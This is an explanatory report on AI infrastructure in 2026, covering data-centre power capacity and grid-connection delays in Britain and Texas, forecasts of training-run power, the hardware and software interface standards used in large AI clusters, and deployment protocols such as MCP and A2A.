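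The ranking changes often and is uncertain. Three weeks earlier, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at only 946 megawatts. About 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, a margin larger than the gap between first and second place.

The largest site under construction is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which is due to reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. The capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 and would pass 4,000 megawatts by then at the same rate, so Fairwater would mark a slowdown. The database leaves out projects that have not broken ground, but a 4,000-megawatt site started now would be hard to open by spring 2028. The trend could still hold if companies enlarge their existing campuses.

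In June 2026, Epoch AI expected six sites to reach a new size above 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of November. Comparing this forecast with what was built gives a rough check on how many of the biggest sites planned for 2026 opened on time.

| Site | Expected size (thousand H100-equivalents) | Expected date | Size at end of November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Atlanta | 740 | 14 June | 769 |
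| New Carlisle | 820 | 21 June | 818 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,100 | 1 July | 1,475 |
| Meta Prometheus | 1,000 | 1 October | 770 |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,000 | 1 November | 1,019 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 990 | 15 November | below 769 |

Four of the six sites reached the milestone. Abilene did so within a week of its forecast date, New Carlisle was four months late, and Fairwater Atlanta and Colossus 2 reached it at some point before December. Prometheus had barely grown since May, and Cedar Rapids was not among the five largest sites. The dates are Epoch AI's forecasts, so some of the slippage could come from revised estimates rather than construction delays.

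Abilene also has about as much computing capacity as an earlier plan called for. *Scaling Intelligence* (August 2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, described OpenAI's plan for a 1.2-gigawatt site there by 2026 with 400,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Each Blackwell is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the plan amounted to about a million H100-equivalents, roughly the number Epoch AI now counts at the site. The rest of Stargate, the $500 billion programme that includes Abilene, is less advanced. Six other American sites were under construction in April, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* projects more than 9 gigawatts in total by 2029.

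### What electricity costs and what waiting costs

New Carlisle's capital cost was about $35 billion when the site had about 1.1 gigawatts of total capacity. Spread that over five years, a common assumption for the life of AI chips, and assume electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour:

capital: $35 billion ÷ 5 = $7 billion a year

electricity: 1,100 MW × 8,760 hours × $60 ≈ $0.58 billion a year

If the price of power doubled, the total would rise from $7.58 billion to $8.16 billion, an increase of under 8%. The true increase is probably smaller, because data centres draw only 60–80% of their capacity on average. Buildings and substations last more than five years, which lowers the annual capital cost, but the total also leaves out interest and staff costs.

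If the site is finished and full of chips but the grid connection is late, each month of waiting wastes a twelfth of $7 billion, or $0.58 billion, which is as much as a year's electricity costs. Paying double for power over all five years would cost an extra $2.9 billion. On these figures, a company should accept the doubled price if it brings the opening forward by more than five months.

A company that foresees the delay can hold back its chip orders and waste much less, but it loses the customers those chips would have served. Either way, delay matters far more than price, so AI companies buy power in ways a utility would consider extravagant.

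### Ways around a slow grid connection

Gas turbines are the most common way to generate power on site. A large combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to drive a second turbine with steam, so it gets more electricity from the same fuel, but it takes three to four years to arrive. AI companies have been buying smaller simple-cycle turbines, derived from jet engines, which can be running in 18 to 24 months. These cost over 50% more in the handful of cases that Epoch AI found. By the arithmetic above, saving a year is easily worth the extra cost.

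The queue for gas turbines is long. By late 2025, GE Vernova, one of the three big makers, had orders reaching into 2028. xAI avoided the wait by renting turbines and importing a dismantled gas plant from overseas. At its first Memphis site, Colossus 1, it ran gas generators while it waited for 300 megawatts of grid power, and it installed some turbines before it had permits. EPRI links to a report that xAI faced a lawsuit over more than 400 megawatts of them.

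Burning gas next to a town produces nitrogen oxides and noise as well as carbon dioxide. A combined-cycle plant typically emits about 0.37 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and a simple-cycle turbine about 0.5. A site the size of New Carlisle running on gas at full power all year would therefore emit about 3.6 million tonnes from a combined-cycle plant, or 4.8 million from simple-cycle turbines, which are faster to install.

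Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They produce very little nitrogen oxide, which makes local permits easier to get, but they still emit carbon dioxide when they run on natural gas. Developers can add them in small modules. They have generally cost more than turbines per unit of capacity, but based on the New Carlisle arithmetic, the extra cost is fairly unimportant if the fuel cells arrive sooner.

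Solar panels with batteries avoid the fuel and most of the local pollution. An off-grid site needs enough panels to run the chips by day and charge the batteries for the night, usually with some gas in reserve. One proposal that Epoch AI describes gives a time to operation of around two years, though its allowances for permits and construction add up to between two and four. Solar also needs a lot of land. Each gigawatt of panels covers about 30 square kilometres, and running a gigawatt of chips takes more than a gigawatt of panels because the sun shines for only part of the day.

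A data centre that agrees to cut its use when demand peaks can connect to the grid without requiring a new power plant. Grids have enough generators and lines to meet demand on the hottest afternoon or coldest morning of the year, so a good part of that capacity is spare for most other hours. Epoch AI cites a study estimating that the existing American grid could take 76 gigawatts of new data centre load if the sites gave up 0.25% of their annual electricity. The cuts would fall in about 85 hours a year, which works out at roughly a quarter of each site's load during those hours.

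Losing 0.25% of a year's computing at New Carlisle would waste about $18 million of capital, compared with $580 million for a one-month delay. Companies should therefore have a strong financial incentive to volunteer for demand-response schemes, and Google has agreed to them in Indiana and Tennessee. But when PJM, the largest American grid operator, proposed to make cuts compulsory if too few volunteered, data-centre companies objected because they did not want worse service than existing customers. The 76-gigawatt estimate may also be optimistic, because nobody has yet run demand response near that scale.

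A developer can also build beside an existing power station and take its output directly. This avoids much of the need for new transmission, but it adds no generation, so the power the data centre uses is no longer available to other customers. Since March 2026, Texas has required new large customers to get the state utility commission's approval before sharing a connection in this way with a generator that was already on the grid, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026).

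### Why connection queues overstate demand

Britain's queue for large electricity connections grew from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 in June 2025. Ofgem (2025) published these figures from network companies' data and repeated them in its July 2026 consultation. Both figures cover contracted connections, a stage beyond applications. Data centres account for about 73 of the 125 gigawatts, and most of the rest belongs to hydrogen plants, industry and transport. People often mistakenly describe the whole queue as applications by data centres.

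Even the 73 gigawatts in Britain's data-centre queue is far more than the country is going to build soon, as its total peak demand was 45 gigawatts. Ofgem multiplied the queue by an average cost of £9.5 million per megawatt and got £693 billion. That is more than the four largest technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026. The average seems to leave out the chips. At New Carlisle's $32 million per megawatt, the same queue would cost about $2.3 trillion.

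A place in the queue costs very little, and planning permission and a grid connection make land much more valuable. Developers therefore apply for several sites and hope that one succeeds. Some never intend to build, and can make a good return by selling just one of their sites. At least 9 gigawatts of the data centre projects in the transmission queue began as applications for batteries. Relatively few companies would fill these data centres with chips, so many developers are chasing the same customers.

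Speculative entries also reserve capacity that a ready project could use and mislead network companies about where to build. Ofgem has proposed a fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt, or about £24–71 million for a 100-megawatt site. Developers would get the money back once the site switches on and lose it if they drop out. They would also have to provide evidence of a credible customer and of orders for electrical equipment with long delivery times. The consultation closed in September 2026, with decisions due later in the year.

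### The Texas pause

Texas has the same problem on a larger scale. By August 2026 its grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of them from data centres. The state's record demand, set in July, was 91 gigawatts.

Texas has been writing stricter rules since a winter storm in 2021, when the grid failed and more than 200 people died. O'Donovan reports in *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom* that fear of a repeat led to a 2025 law that lets ERCOT cut off data centres in an emergency. The law covers customers of 75 megawatts or more, who must also disclose any similar connection requests they have made elsewhere in Texas. To enter ERCOT's first group study, Batch Zero, most applicants had to put up $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is under 0.2%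 of New Carlisle's cost per megawatt, so it seems unlikely to deter many speculators.

On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue and told regulators not to connect any more until it was finished. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) reports that he wanted details of ownership, financing, water, power and the effect on neighbours. The same day, ERCOT postponed Batch Zero and stopped giving data centres of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. On 21 September Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres.

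Permits resumed in mid-November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign that the whole freeze had ended, despite some news reports that it had. As of 28 November, ERCOT had published no notice lifting the grid pause. ERCOT's findings were due on 10 December, and the utility commission planned to discuss them a week later.

The audit period gave a better idea of how much of the queue is real. In September ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects with 66 gigawatts in the top tier of Batch Zero and another 158 with 128 gigawatts in a second tier. It excluded 373 projects with 302 gigawatts, about three-fifths of the capacity it sorted. An excluded project may still be real, since a serious developer can miss a deadline. But the top tier alone equals nearly three-quarters of the state's record demand, and some of its projects may never be built.

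According to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), the pause may not have applied to sites that generate all their own power or lie in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region. This gives developers another reason to install turbines, which residents object to, along with noise, light, water use and electricity bills. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that soon after permits resumed, regulators approved an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre in Cameron County, where activists had protested against it.

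Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until lawmakers could write stricter rules. She takes office in January 2027, so the pause, which began as an audit, could last well into that year. Epoch AI tracks more large AI sites in Texas than in any other state.

### Will power stop the growth?

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. Anthropic has estimated that AI in the United States will need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, from an energy system not equipped for such rapid growth. Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* similarly predicted that power would limit the largest training runs before chip manufacturing did.

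By December 2025 Epoch AI was arguing that people overrate the difficulty of powering AI in America. The country's power supply had barely grown for decades, but demand had barely grown either. If regulation had been holding back supply that people wanted, prices should have risen, but after inflation they stayed roughly flat for twenty years. Epoch AI concluded that the country had not tried to build quickly. It assumed that AI would need 100 gigawatts by 2030, about a tenth of America's peak capacity, and looked for ways to supply it.

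Gas is the largest source of new power. GE Vernova and Siemens plan to produce a combined total of about 245 gigawatts of turbines from 2026 to 2030, but American customers account for only about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens's. If turbine deliveries match those shares, the United States would gain about 57 gigawatts, counting only the 80% of gas capacity that grid planners rely on at peak demand. New solar farms would add the equivalent of another 40 gigawatts if construction continues at the 2024 rate.

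That makes 97 gigawatts, almost exactly what AI needs, but only if AI gets all of it. The optimistic case therefore depends on AI companies outbidding other buyers, manufacturers building more turbines than they plan to, or demand being flexible. Judging by the New Carlisle example, AI companies can afford to outbid others, but the Texas example suggests that voters may not let them.

Epoch AI concludes that power will add months, not years, to construction times. This mostly fits what happened in 2026, when the biggest sites kept growing and the measurable delay at New Carlisle was about four months. In Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, Juan Arismendi-Zambrano of University College Dublin blames local bottlenecks rather than an absolute global lack of electricity, which is consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion. Power therefore seems to be slowing the industry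 as a whole rather than stopping it, though it would be a much more serious constraint for a company with $35 billion of chips waiting on one late substation.

The harder test is a single enormous training run, because it needs so much power in one place. EPRI and Epoch AI project that the largest run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, up from 100–150 megawatts in 2025. They derive the growth in power from three other trends:

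growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

Training compute has been growing about 4.2-fold a year. Each year, hardware does 33–52% more work per watt, and training runs should get 10–20% longer, which spreads the same work over more days. At the middle of these ranges, the power needed for training grows about 2.6-fold a year; the full range is 2.2 to 2.9. In a little over four years, 150 megawatts would grow to between 4 and 5 gigawatts at the low rate and about 15 at the high rate.

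The higher rates assume that companies will build bigger clusters rather than tolerate much longer training runs, but companies might equally well accept slower growth in compute. The forecast also assumes there will be enough electricity, and Epoch AI warns that the upper end may not be feasible by 2030. Four gigawatts looks reachable, since Fairwater Wisconsin should have about 2.7 gigawatts, including cooling, by 2028. Sixteen gigawatts would require the entire capacity of about six such sites, all used by one developer to train one model, unless the developer can split the training between distant places.

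## Hardware and software standards for large AI clusters

A developer training one model on hundreds of thousands of accelerators, at one site or several, has to get them to exchange data fast enough that few sit idle. The chips must also fit the racks, accept the building's power and run the developer's code. Engineers meet each of these requirements with an interface standard. Industry bodies publish some of the standards for anyone to use, while others each belong to a single company, most often Nvidia.

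A common interface helps the industry grow because buyers can divide an order among several suppliers, designers can spread the cost of a part over many customers, and operators can keep their racks and switches when they replace the chips. The drawbacks take longer to appear. Standards committees are slow because every member has a product to protect. A firm that designs both ends of a cable can usually make the connection faster than one built to a specification that has to suit thirty firms. Once most programs and equipment follow one interface, customers find it expensive to move even to a better one, a problem economists call lock-in.

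### Why market leaders resist common standards

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) works out who gains when products become compatible. In its model, a buyer will pay up to r + v(y) for a product, where r is the product's value to that buyer with no other users and v(y) is the extra value of having y users on the same network. For computers, the extra value comes from software, because programmers write more of it for machines that many people own. With two firms, y counts both firms' customers if their products are compatible and only one firm's customers if they are not.

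Let A be the highest value of r among buyers. When n firms share one network, their total sales z satisfy

z = n/(n + 1) × (A + v(z))

With production costs set to zero, each firm's profit in the model equals the square of its sales. This example has two firms and uses invented values of A = 4 and v(y) = 4√y. If the products are incompatible and everyone expects the leader to dominate, the rival can't sell anything at a price above zero, so only the leader sells (n = 1). If the products are compatible, both firms sell (n = 2).

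| | Incompatible, leader dominates | Compatible |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's sales | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| Rival's sales | 0 | 5.9 |
| Leader's profit | 56 | 35 |
| Rival's profit | 0 | 35 |
| Buyers' gain | 28 | 70 |

Compatibility would more than double the buyers' gain, but the leader would lose over a third of its profit, so it refuses. Katz and Shapiro found the same tendency in general: firms with large networks oppose compatibility even where it would raise total welfare. Firms with small networks favour it, sometimes even where it costs society more than it is worth. When AMD calls for open standards, it is therefore asking for what a smaller firm would want in any case. (The model covers a single period, so it can't show how long a leader keeps its lead.)

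### The gains from a standard shipping container

In 1956 Malcom McLean, an American trucking entrepreneur, began shipping goods in large metal containers that cranes could move between trucks and ships. Each shipping line chose the container size that suited its own routes. The US Federal Maritime Board set standard sizes in 1961 and offered construction subsidies only for ships designed to carry them. After a compromise with the Europeans, the International Organization for Standardization agreed on sizes in 1964, and it agreed on strength and lifting rules in 1965. Any carrier could then handle a leasing company's containers, so leasing companies could expand their fleets and shippers could rent containers instead of buying them.

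Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller (2015), in *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade*, used data on 157 countries from 1962 to 1990 to estimate how much containerisation increased trade. They counted a pair of countries as containerised from the year when both had container ports or rail terminals, and compared trade growth in those pairs with growth in the others. The estimated increase after 15 years was about 1,240% for trade between developed countries and 900% for all countries.

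These figures are probably far too high. In the full sample, trade between later adopters was already growing at a different rate before containers arrived, and the authors warn against attributing the whole difference to containers. So they also compared goods that fit into a container with goods that do not, among pairs of countries that had already adopted containers. Trade in goods that fit grew 17.4% more between developed countries and 14.1% more worldwide, though the worldwide gap took 10 to 15 years to appear. This estimate is more believable but could be too low, because it leaves out any benefit to both kinds of goods, such as less crowded ports.

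Neither estimate isolates the effect of the standard itself. Containers also brought new cranes, larger ships and fewer dockers, and European dock workers' productivity rose from 1.7 tons an hour in 1965 to 30 by 1970–71. The analogy with AI is also imperfect because shipping lines lost little performance by compromising on size, since a 35-foot box carries goods about as well as a 40-foot one, whereas a slower chip link leaves expensive accelerators idle. The shipping industry could also spend nine years reaching agreement, while Nvidia would release several generations of chips in that time.

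### From memory to the building's power supply

The table runs from the memory beside the chip up to the software that developers write.

| Interface | What it connects | Who controls it | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | Memory stacks and logic dies | JEDEC, a chip-industry standards body | Nearly all leading accelerators |
| NVLink | Accelerators in a rack | Nvidia | Nvidia's rack-scale systems |
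| UALink | Accelerators in a rack | A consortium including AMD, Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Very little so far |
| InfiniBand | Racks | A trade association, but Nvidia dominates the equipment | Many Nvidia clusters |
| Ethernet | Racks | IEEE, an engineers' association; the Ultra Ethernet Consortium writes the AI extensions | Ethernet widespread, the extensions new |
| Open Rack | Servers, rack and power supply | Open Compute Project | Common among hyperscalers |
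| 800-volt power | Building and rack | No single body | Early; Nvidia planned its main launch for 2027 |
| Number formats | Model weights and arithmetic circuits | Chipmakers, partly through the Open Compute Project | 8-bit common, 4-bit spreading |
| CUDA | Programs and Nvidia chips | Nvidia | The default on Nvidia chips |
| PyTorch | Model code and many makes of chip | A non-profit foundation | Most AI research |
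| Triton | Custom routines and GPUs | An open project that OpenAI started | Common for Nvidia GPUs, also runs on AMD's |
| XLA | Model code and TPUs or other chips | An open project that Google started | The usual route to TPUs |

JEDEC's HBM specification lets an accelerator designer put one kind of memory interface on its die and buy from any of the three memory makers, though it does not increase supply when memory is short. HBM4, published in April 2025, has 2,048 data connections per stack at up to 8 gigabits per second each, or about 2 terabytes per second in total. Nvidia is asking for 11 gigabits per second per connection, which would give 2.8 terabytes per second. A stack that only meets the standard is therefore too slow for Nvidia, which may be left with two suppliers or even one.

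Accelerators need fast links because a large model doesn't fit on one. Each holds part of the model, and they exchange intermediate results many times for every word of output. Epoch AI modelled inference speed and identified network delay as a critical bottleneck. In Nvidia's current racks, NVLink connects 72 GPUs and gives each one roughly ten to twenty times the bandwidth of its connection to other racks.

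Nvidia's main competitors have links of their own. Amazon's NeuronLink connects 64 Trainium2 chips into what sgopaluni, in *Not all "AI Chips" do the same thing*, calls one logical machine. Google's TPU 8t goes up to 9,600 chips in a "superpod", and a second network connects 14 superpods, or 134,400 chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's $250B AI Chip Opportunity Takes Aim At NVDA*. (A bigger group is not automatically better. In Nvidia's rack, every GPU reaches every other through a single layer of switches, while data in a huge group may have to take several steps.)

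UALink is the open alternative to Nvidia's NVLink. AMD, Google, Microsoft and others announced it in May 2024 and published a specification for up to 1,024 accelerators in April 2025, but designing chips to a new specification takes years. Nvidia responded in 2025 by licensing NVLink to makers of other chips, and Amazon, a UALink member, said its Trainium4 would support NVLink. Nvidia still decides who gets a licence, and it still sells its own switches.

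Open standards have done much better between racks. InfiniBand was built for supercomputers and avoids losing data in transit. Ordinary Ethernet drops data when a link is overloaded and has to resend it, which can stall thousands of chips waiting for one message. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's first specification, from June 2025, reduces this problem by spreading each message over many paths and letting the pieces arrive out of order. xAI had already built Colossus 1 with Nvidia's own improved Ethernet. Nvidia also sells InfiniBand, so it can profit from either network.

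A larger switch makes a larger cluster practical. If each switch has k ports, two layers of switches can connect k²/2 chips. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 carries 102.4 terabits per second, enough for 512 ports of 200 gigabits:

512² ÷ 2 = 131,072 chips

Switches with half as many ports could connect at most 32,768 devices in two layers. A bigger cluster would need a third layer, which would add cables and delay. The Tomahawk 6 entered volume production in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)*. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that by September a J.P. Morgan analyst had heard the chip was nearly sold out for the following year.

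The Open Compute Project, which Facebook founded in 2011, publishes rack designs that any manufacturer can build. Nvidia contributed the design of its Blackwell rack in 2024, but the chips and NVLink inside remain proprietary. The next change is from the 54 volts used inside a Blackwell rack to 800 volts. Current equals power divided by voltage, so a 130-kilowatt rack draws about 2,400 amperes at 54 volts but only about 160 at 800. The heat lost in a given conductor is proportional to the square of the current, so it would fall by a factor of more than 200. Google, Meta and Microsoft have worked through the Open Compute Project on a supply at plus and minus 400 volts. This also puts 800 volts between the conductors, but equipment for one scheme may not work with the other. An operator that wires a building for today's racks may have to rebuild part of it within a few years.

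### How smaller number formats save memory

A number format divides a fixed number of bits between range and precision. FP16, a 16-bit format, can only represent numbers up to 65,504, and values in large-model training often exceed that. BF16 also has 16 bits but uses more of them for range, so it reaches about 3.4 × 10³⁸ with larger gaps between values. The most common version of FP8 has 256 possible values between −448 and 448, as the blog dangkai4u explains.

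Storing a model with a trillion weights takes

16 bits: 10¹² × 16 ÷ 8 = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes

4 bits: 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 × 10¹² bytes = 0.5 terabytes

The same memory therefore holds four times as many weights. With 288 gigabytes on each Rubin GPU, the model would need seven GPUs at 16 bits and two at 4 bits, not counting the memory needed for users' requests. The real saving is slightly smaller because Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, stores an extra 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 weights, which brings the total to 0.56 terabytes. Halving the number of bits also roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

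The drawback of 4-bit numbers is rounding error. Before scaling, a number in NVFP4 can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these, so a weight of 2.4 becomes 2, an error of 17%. Many such errors cancel out across a large model, so a finished model can lose little accuracy. Training is harder because errors build up over many steps. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, Anand and Su (2025) found that formats with shared scaling factors repeatedly made training unstable, but also found ways to reduce the problem. Nvidia's engineers reported in 2025 that a 12-billion-weight model trained mostly in 4 bits scored 62.58% on a difficult knowledge test, compared with 62.62% for training in 8 bits. The difference is negligible, but the result comes from the company that sells the format, and leading models are far larger.

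Lockwood's *Low precision training* describes how engineers train with fewer bits by dividing a neural network into regions that tolerate 8 bits and regions that need 16, then watching the run for damage. The memory breakdown in NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* still shows 32-bit numbers for the optimiser, the part of the software that tracks how to adjust each weight. Lower precision therefore saves less memory in training than in inference.

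New number formats take years to become standard. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) traces the formats used to train 272 notable models. FP16 and BF16 each took about three years to reach half of new models and became the default within five. Nvidia and Intel both introduced chips with FP8 in 2022, as The Next Platform reported at the time. If FP8 follows the same pattern, it would become the standard by about 2028.

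Two completed cycles are little evidence for a forecast, and the sample may lag behind current practice. Epoch AI could not identify the format of 565 of its 837 models, including many recent high-profile ones, and the biggest models tend to adopt new formats first. Its notes on chip sales already describe 8-bit formats as widely used for training at major AI companies, so the leading developers seem to be well ahead of the 2028 forecast, with everyone else following.

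The gains from smaller number formats are also running out. Patel (2024) reports Nvidia's claim that single chips became 1,000 times faster over ten years, with smaller formats contributing a factor of up to 16 and better manufacturing processes a factor of 2.5. But a 2-bit number has only four possible values, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink formats further.

### CUDA and the cost of moving software

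Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, which has a standard command for each common operation, such as multiplying two matrices. To carry out a command, PyTorch calls a kernel, a small program written for a particular chip. On an Nvidia GPU, the kernel usually comes from a CUDA library that Nvidia has refined over many years. On a TPU, the XLA compiler translates the whole model into the chip's instructions. With Triton, a programmer writes a kernel in a language close to Python, and Triton compiles it for Nvidia or AMD GPUs.

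A PyTorch model can therefore run on another chip with few changes, but it may run slowly. Developers who switch lose their custom kernels, their debugging tools and years of knowledge about what goes wrong on large clusters. AMD's MI300X has 58% more memory bandwidth than the H100, but AICI's *AI Hardware* judges that AMD's software needs more engineering effort to reach comparable performance. Amazon's Neuron software supports PyTorch and Google's JAX, according to ai-suka's *Non-GPU AI Accelerators* (2026), but has a smaller community than CUDA. A larger community provides the value that Katz and Shapiro call v(y), because a programmer with a problem on an Nvidia chip is much more likely to find that someone else has already solved it.

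### Did integrated systems scale faster?

On the figures for the end of 2025, they did. Voronoi's *Ranked* gives these shipments for the fourth quarter, in H100-equivalents.

| Designer | Shipments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

Nvidia and Google each design the chip, its links and much of its software together. AMD, which relies most on open standards, shipped less than a tenth as much compute as Nvidia. The fastest growth on record also came from an integrated system. New AI computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, led by the H100, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, according to Epoch AI. (Epoch AI's data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others, so the early growth mostly reflects Nvidia.)

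An integrated firm can change the chip, the link and the software in the same year without needing other companies to agree. But Nvidia also had a long lead in software and far larger orders at TSMC, so closed interfaces may not explain its success. Nvidia and Google also depend on open standards, since they buy HBM built to JEDEC's specification. They have generally kept control of the links that determine speed and shared the interfaces where they need many suppliers.

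The jump in TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 looks like the best evidence that buyers can escape Nvidia. Over a longer period the growth is less remarkable. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, put that quarter at 2 million H100-equivalents, which is 2.05 times the 976,000 shipped three quarters earlier. If the whole market grew at its usual 2.5-fold a year, it would have doubled too:

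2.5^(3/4) ≈ 2.0

By these numbers, Google kept its share and took little from Nvidia. Google may have gained some share in the third quarter, because Nvidia was between chip generations and had recorded no Rubin sales by July. The two Google figures may cover slightly different sets of chips.

### What Anthropic's three chip families show

Anthropic uses Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. It had ordered $21 billion of TPU racks by December 2025, according to *Anthropic's $21B Broadcom Order Signals TPU Momentum vs Nvidia* (2025), and Introl's *AI Accelerators Beyond GPUs* reports that Amazon had deployed more than 500,000 Trainium2 chips to train Anthropic's models. SemiAnalysis says that Anthropic uses its TPUs mainly for training, which is harder to move between chips than inference, so switching chips is possible even for the most demanding work.

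Whether it pays depends mostly on the size of the buyer. SemiAnalysis, which sells research on these chips, found that the Ironwood TPU gives up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300. The same work would then cost two-thirds as much, a saving of one-third. Suppose that keeping a second chip family running well takes 500 engineers at $1 million a year each (invented figures). The company breaks even when the work it moves would have cost

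$0.5 billion ÷ ⅓ = $1.5 billion a year on Nvidia's chips

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so it could pay many times over for the engineers needed to switch from CUDA. A start-up that spends $10 million a year would save at most $3.3 million by switching, enough to pay for three of those engineers. Leaving CUDA is therefore harder for small companies and universities than for the largest companies.

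OpenAI has followed Anthropic and plans to buy TPUs, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. Broadcom has also begun to ship the first chip OpenAI designed itself, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* (2025) claims that customers benefit from TPUs "even before turning one on", presumably because a credible alternative helps them negotiate with Nvidia. Dependence on one supplier has other risks. Asianet Newsable's *More Pain For NVDA?* reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in late 2026, and that the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo thinks uncertainty about his successor is helping Google discuss plans beyond 2028 with customers.

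Buyers have probably turned to other chips as much because of shortages as because of price. Nvidia still cannot meet demand, which has left room for Google, according to The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* (2026). Some buyers might therefore stop switching if Nvidia could supply enough chips.

Portable software helps a single buyer get compute more than it increases the world's total supply. A developer that moves from GPUs to TPUs has mostly changed its place in the queue for TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers. Total supply grows only if the second chip does more work per wafer or uses a part of the supply chain that the first does not, such as Intel's packaging.

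## Standards and workplace changes needed to deploy AI

A developer can put a new model on sale worldwide in a day, but on its own the model does little more than answer questions. To process claims with it, an insurer has to let it read customer files and write to the payments system, and decide which claims it may settle alone. Shared protocols have made connecting models to other software much easier since 2024. Reorganizing work is slower, and factories took decades to do it when they switched to electricity.

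### How a shared protocol saves connectors

Suppose that companies want to use 10 models with 50 tools, such as databases, calendars and accounting programs. If every pairing needs its own connector, programmers have to write

10 × 50 = 500 connectors

If all the makers follow one protocol, each model and each tool needs only one adapter:

10 + 50 = 60 adapters

Engineers call this the "M-times-N problem", as AlgeriaTech News explains. Adding an eleventh model would take 50 more connectors under the old method but one more adapter under the new. A firm that uses a single model and writes everything itself saves nothing, because it needs 51 adapters instead of 50 connectors. Single-model firms therefore gain mainly because toolmakers have already written the adapters for their tools.

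The best-known protocol of this kind is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. The application that the user sees, such as a chat program, is the host. As hed0rah, in *Model Context Protocol*, sets out, the host runs one client for each server, and a server is a program that offers tools or data. Say an employee asks the chat program for the company's refund policy. Under the version of July 2026, the request goes like this:

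1. The client can ask the server which protocol versions and features it supports. This step is optional.
2. The client asks for the tool list. The server returns each tool's name, a description and the inputs it accepts. One tool, `search_docs`, takes a text query.
3. The host gives the list to the model together with the employee's question. The model chooses `search_docs` and writes the query "refund policy".
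4. The client sends the call, which contains the tool's name, the query, the protocol version and the client's own capabilities.
5. The server runs the search and returns the text it found, with a flag that marks any error, according to the unofficial guide MCP Explained. The host adds the text to the model's input, and the model answers or calls another tool.

The model never touches the database. It only writes a request, which the host can refuse to send.

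Before July, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) client and server began with a handshake, and the server could issue a session number for later requests. Busy services run on many machines, and a request failed if it reached one that had no record of the session. Now every request carries all the protocol information it needs, so any machine can answer it. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) calls this a break with the earlier standard. According to the protocol's *Key Changes*, a server that needs to keep information between calls now gives the client a reference to send back.

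### MCP, A2A and OpenAI's API format

Agents from different companies also need a way to pass work to each other. Connecting every pair of 20 agents separately would require 190 connections (20 × 19 ÷ 2). Agent2Agent (A2A) replaces these with one shared method. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents use the card to send that agent tasks. Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

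Programs use AI models through an application programming interface, or API. The most widely copied API format is OpenAI's Chat Completions, in which a program sends a list of messages and the name of a model and gets a reply. Google, Anthropic and several open-source tools accept requests in this format, so a programmer can often change models by editing an address, an access key and a model name. The new model may still ignore some settings or respond differently to the same instructions, so the programmer has to test it.

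| | MCP | A2A | OpenAI's API format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connects | AI applications and tools | Agents and other agents | Programs and models |
| Origin | Anthropic, November 2024 | Google, April 2025 | OpenAI, March 2023 |
| Who runs it | Agentic AI Foundation, since December 2025 | Agentic AI Foundation, since August 2026 | OpenAI |
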